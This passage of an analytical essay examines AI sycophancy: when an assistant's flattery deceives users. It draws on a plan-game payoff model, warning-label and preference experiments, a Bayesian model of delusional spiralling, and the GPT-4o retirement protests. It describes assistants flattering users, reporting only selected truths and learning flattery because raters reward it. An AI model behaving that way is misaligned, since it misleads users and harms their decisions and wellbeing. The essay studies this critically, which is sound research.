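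A regulator or company trying to protect users should treat the user as the receiver and look at what happened after the conversation. Harm matters here because it shows which cases are urgent, and the source of the behaviour matters less. In the Meta researchers' tests, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The profile caused this increase without any further training, so an investigation that looked only at raters would miss it.

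The same model can be judged deceptive for one of these two purposes and not for the other. Raters might reward praise that misled them, while users ask only about trivial plans and lose nothing. Or raters might correctly reward praise for good plans, but the model might learn to praise bad plans too, which would greatly harm users. Anyone who calls a trained model deceptive should therefore say whom it misled, who rewarded it and who was harmed, since these can be three different people.

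## Receivers who know they are being flattered

Sometimes the person who reads the flattery also rewards it, lives with the result, wants it and knows that it is flattery. This is the hardest case for the definitions, because it isn't obvious that a person who knows what the assistant is doing has been deceived.

### When every assistant praises every plan

Suppose every assistant in the plan game flatters. A user who knows this learns nothing from praise, so their probability that the plan is sound stays at 1/2 and they revise the plan. Fallis and Lewis call a signal that senders use in every state uninformative rather than misleading, so if deception requires a misleading signal, nobody has deceived this user.

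Yet users average 6.5, when they would average 8.5 with honest assistants. The whole loss falls on owners of sound plans, who revise needlessly. The praise they received was true, but it didn't help them because owners of flawed plans received it too.

A user who wrongly believes that only half of assistants flatter does worse. Praise raises this user's estimate of the probability that a plan is good to 2/3, so they launch every plan, for an average payoff of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5.0. The table also includes a user whose belief is closer to the truth but who is still too trusting.

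| What the user believes | P(sound) after praise | Act | Average welfare | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every assistant flatters (correct) | 0.50 | Revise | 6.5 | 9 |
| Four in five flatter | 0.56 | Revise | 6.5 | 9 |
| Half flatter | 0.67 | Launch | 5.0 | 9 |

The user who believes that four in five assistants flatter is slightly too confident about a flawed plan, but makes the same decision as the user who knows the truth. The most trusting user would therefore gain 1.5 points by becoming aware of the flattery. The other 2 points are lost even when the user isn't deceived, because no assistant will say which plans are flawed. Approval is 9 in every case, so a developer who looks only at ratings can't tell which users are discounting the praise.

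Fallis and Lewis would say the informed user is kept in the dark. They note that some researchers also count keeping someone in the dark as deception, because it stops the person from becoming better informed. On that view, the assistants deceive even a user who knows exactly what they are doing. That seems wrong, although the user still has a reasonable complaint.

Knowing that flattery is common doesn't always prevent deception. A poker player can fall for a bluff while knowing that opponents bluff, and users in the original mixed population could be deceived even though they knew that half of all assistants flattered. Accurate labels showing which assistants flattered would help them more, raising their overall average from 6.75 to 7.5. Users of honest assistants would average 8.5 and users of flatterers 6.5.

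### Whether people discount flattery

Real warning labels have had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to an assistant about a real conflict. They had told the assistant to treat each person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying only that the assistant was AI, which made no detectable difference. A third read that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

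The table gives the effects of the two stronger labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the assistant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Would return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Felt in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willing to repair | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

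Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed what people thought of the assistant without reliably reducing its influence. That is fair, but the effects on feeling in the right are only slightly smaller than the effects on perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals for feeling in the right extend to −0.19 and −0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. So the labels may have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't confirm. The null result is firmer for the strongest label's effect on willingness to repair, where the interval rules out an improvement above 0.09.

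The experiment also had no candid assistant for comparison, so it can't show how much of the flattery's influence remained despite the banner. The banner may have been too mild, since it said the assistant "may" agree, although the researchers had told the assistant to take the user's side every time. In the plan game, users should ignore praise only if they think more than 4/7 of assistants flatter.

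The labels did not significantly change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. This gives some support to the plan game's assumption that praise stays pleasant when people know it is easily given. It also fits a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite as evidence that flattery affects people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

Outside experiments, many users notice flattery without being told it is there. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others compared its answers with those of rival models. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom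 instructions for reducing flattery, according to a rough count based on word lists.

One user had learned to skip the compliments. This works against empty praise, but not against an assistant that doesn't mention the missing lease, because skipping compliments doesn't reveal what was left out. ChatGPT had convinced another user that a project would succeed. When the user learned that the praise might be automatic, they lost all motivation and gave up. Nobody knows whether the project was any good. If it was, this user resembles the owner of a sound plan, who loses out because they can no longer tell from praise that the plan is good.

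### An ideal reasoner who suspects flattery

One might expect a perfectly rational user to avoid both mistakes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that flattery can still sometimes lead such a user to near-certainty about something false. In their model, a user talks to a chatbot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose they are, and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

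1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies with whatever claim would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it accurately.
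4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer.

The first user considered assumes that every reply is impartial. For her, each reply multiplies the odds by 3/2 toward one answer or the other. Because 1.5¹² is about 130, she becomes more than 99% confident in the false answer once she has heard 12 more replies for it than for the true one. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered, because she became certain of whichever answer she happened to state first.

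Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth made false certainty less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. When the user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, compared with 0.4 for a piece picked at random. When she states the true opinion, the chance is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. So if she gives the true answer a probability of p and the chatbot always flatters, the chance that its next reply supports the truth is

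0.84 × p + 0.36 × (1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p

This falls below 1/2 once p is below about 0.29. From then on, the chatbot's accurate reports tend to lead her further from the truth.

The informed user in the model knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then infers both π and the answer from the replies. She reached false certainty much less often than the trusting user. But when the chatbot could invent evidence, she still reached it significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot for π from 0.1 to 0.5. Above that, the chatbot flattered often enough for her to detect it and stop relying on its replies. When the chatbot reported only true evidence, the increase was significant from 0.2 upwards, and larger than when it could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected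 truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

If her assumptions about the chatbot are right, the informed user is still rarely fooled. When she first reaches 99% confidence, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Since the two answers start out equally likely, she becomes 99% confident in the wrong one in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases can be small, but point out that even a small increase matters across a very large number of users.

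In the model, the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, so she can't ask a doctor or a friend. She also knows how strong each piece of evidence is, and gets no pleasure from agreement. Real people reason less carefully but have other sources. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose delusions the press reported. Both kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

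For a wary user, then, as in the plan game, occasional flattery can be more misleading than constant flattery.

### Three ways of wanting flattery

Some people notice flattery and don't want to discount it. Chandra and colleagues quote a user in earlier research who thought a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Whether an assistant deceives such a user depends on what the user has agreed to. Choosing a flattering assistant is different from agreeing to hear a particular falsehood, and neither is the same as deceiving oneself.

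The best evidence on choice comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

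This shows that many people like flattery, but not that they consent to being misled by it. The assistants were labelled only A, B and C, and each conversation lasted three turns, so people may not have realised that one of them would agree with almost anything. Accurate labels might change the result a little. In the warning experiment, the label about agreement reduced people's willingness to return by 0.15 standard deviations. If labels shifted this choice by the same amount, and preferences were normally distributed, the share choosing the sycophantic assistant would fall only to about 49%.

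Agreeing to a particular falsehood is closer to real consent. An actor about to go on stage might ask an assistant to say that the dress rehearsal was wonderful. The actor knows the assistant would say so however the rehearsal went, so the reply carries no information and misleads nobody. It may still calm the actor's nerves.

A standing request is harder to judge. A novelist might ask an assistant to mention only the flaws she could realistically fix, and let it decide which those are. If it then praises a hopeless chapter, she can't tell whether it judges the chapter to be good or is sparing her feelings. The praise may mislead her, but she has agreed to this. Fallis and Lewis's definition has no exception for consent, so the praise is deception if the assistant benefits. Anthropic's description covers only false beliefs a person hasn't consented to, so it doesn't count the praise as deception.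 Anthropic's exception seems right here, as long as the novelist understood how often the assistant might spare her. However, she also learns less from its praise for her good chapters.

Self-deception is a different case. Suppose the restaurant owner tells an assistant to be supportive about everything, and a week later takes its support as a sign that the plan is sound. The correct probability is still 1/2, but the owner acts as if it were 2/3 and launches. This owner does as badly as the user who believed that only half of assistants flatter.

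It is unclear whether the assistant has misled this owner. Fallis and Lewis assume that receivers respond best to the sender's actual strategy, so that their examples of deception don't depend on anyone being ignorant or irrational. Under that assumption, the praise is uninformative and the owner has made their own mistake. But Fallis and Lewis also say the assumption isn't essential, and if we look at what the owner came to believe, the praise did mislead them. The first approach is better for assigning blame, but a developer deciding whether to offer such a setting should use the second, because an owner who loses their savings is just as badly off if they chose the setting themselves.

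### What people defend when they defend validation

Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study defended validation. The researchers estimate that positive and negative feelings about sycophancy each appeared in just under 10% of the discussion. These figures are weak evidence because they come from counting emotional words, and a post can contain happy words without approving of flattery.

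The individual arguments are more informative. One user who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking help took courage. Another compared its manner to unconditional positive regard, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting clients without judging them. A third defended a woman going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful even though, according to an article about her, it never challenged her.

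The first two users were not asking for falsehoods. Seeking help often takes courage, and a therapist can accept a client without agreeing that everyone else is to blame for the divorce. The third case is harder, because an assistant that never challenges someone may leave out things they need to know. Other users in the same forum described the risks. One with health anxiety said that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and made the anxiety worse.

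### The protests over GPT-4o

The largest public defence of an agreeable model began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

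The second removal also met resistance. Campaigners called it a "calculated breach of trust" in the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

These protests are weak evidence that users wanted flattery. GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version in April 2025, before the protests began, and the protesters gave other reasons for wanting the model back. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying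 on it for work or other tasks. Some people missed its creativity. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (a different Wu from the one who secretly swapped people's choices), studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that users also questioned whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions fairly.

It is also hard to tell how many people felt this way. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. OpenAI said just 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but it had restored the model only for paying subscribers. It didn't say whether the percentage included users without access.

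The protesters' strongest argument was about autonomy. One compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" from a child who knows what it wants. This is the familiar objection to paternalism, but these users had an unusually good basis for their choice, because many had used GPT-4o for months, tried its replacement and still preferred the older model. According to Wu, OpenAI also confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. The users most attached to GPT-4o probably cared most about its replies in those conversations.

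One reply is that months of flattery may have produced the preference, as with the writer who came to want only admiration. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence for this. People's sense of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. If flattery becomes more rewarding with use, wanting to keep it is weak evidence that a person would have agreed to it at the start.

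But this reply has limits. In the experiment where people chose among three assistants, most preferred the sycophantic one after a conversation of only three turns, which gave it very little time to change what they wanted. Some had probably grown used to flattery from other assistants, but people also enjoyed being agreed with long before chatbots existed. And experience shapes nearly every preference, including the preference for honest criticism. The reply is most convincing when the preference depends on a mistake. Someone who wants to keep an assistant because its praise seems to prove their talent would have less reason to keep it after learning that it praises everyone, but the same discovery would give no such reason to someone who simply likes its gentle tone.

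### How to test for consent

Researchers could test this with people who use an agreeable assistant and say they want to keep it. They would first show each person how the assistant responds to weak work, including some of the person's own. Each participant would then use an equally warm but more candid assistant for a month and choose between the two, both accurately labeled. People who still chose the flattering one would have made an informed choice after a break from flattery. Neither the protests nor the experiment with three assistants can provide evidence of such a choice.

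The researchers would also need to check whether those people discount the praise. Before and after each answer, participants could estimate the chance that an independent editor would accept their work, and earn a bonus for accuracy. If they know the assistant praises everything, its praise shouldn't change their estimates. Suppose half of the submissions are good enough, but people's average estimate rises from 50% to 60% after praise. The assistant would then be misleading them even though they chose it knowingly. In the plan game, an estimate of 60% is just low enough for the user to revise, so the mistake would do no harm, but at 65% they would launch.
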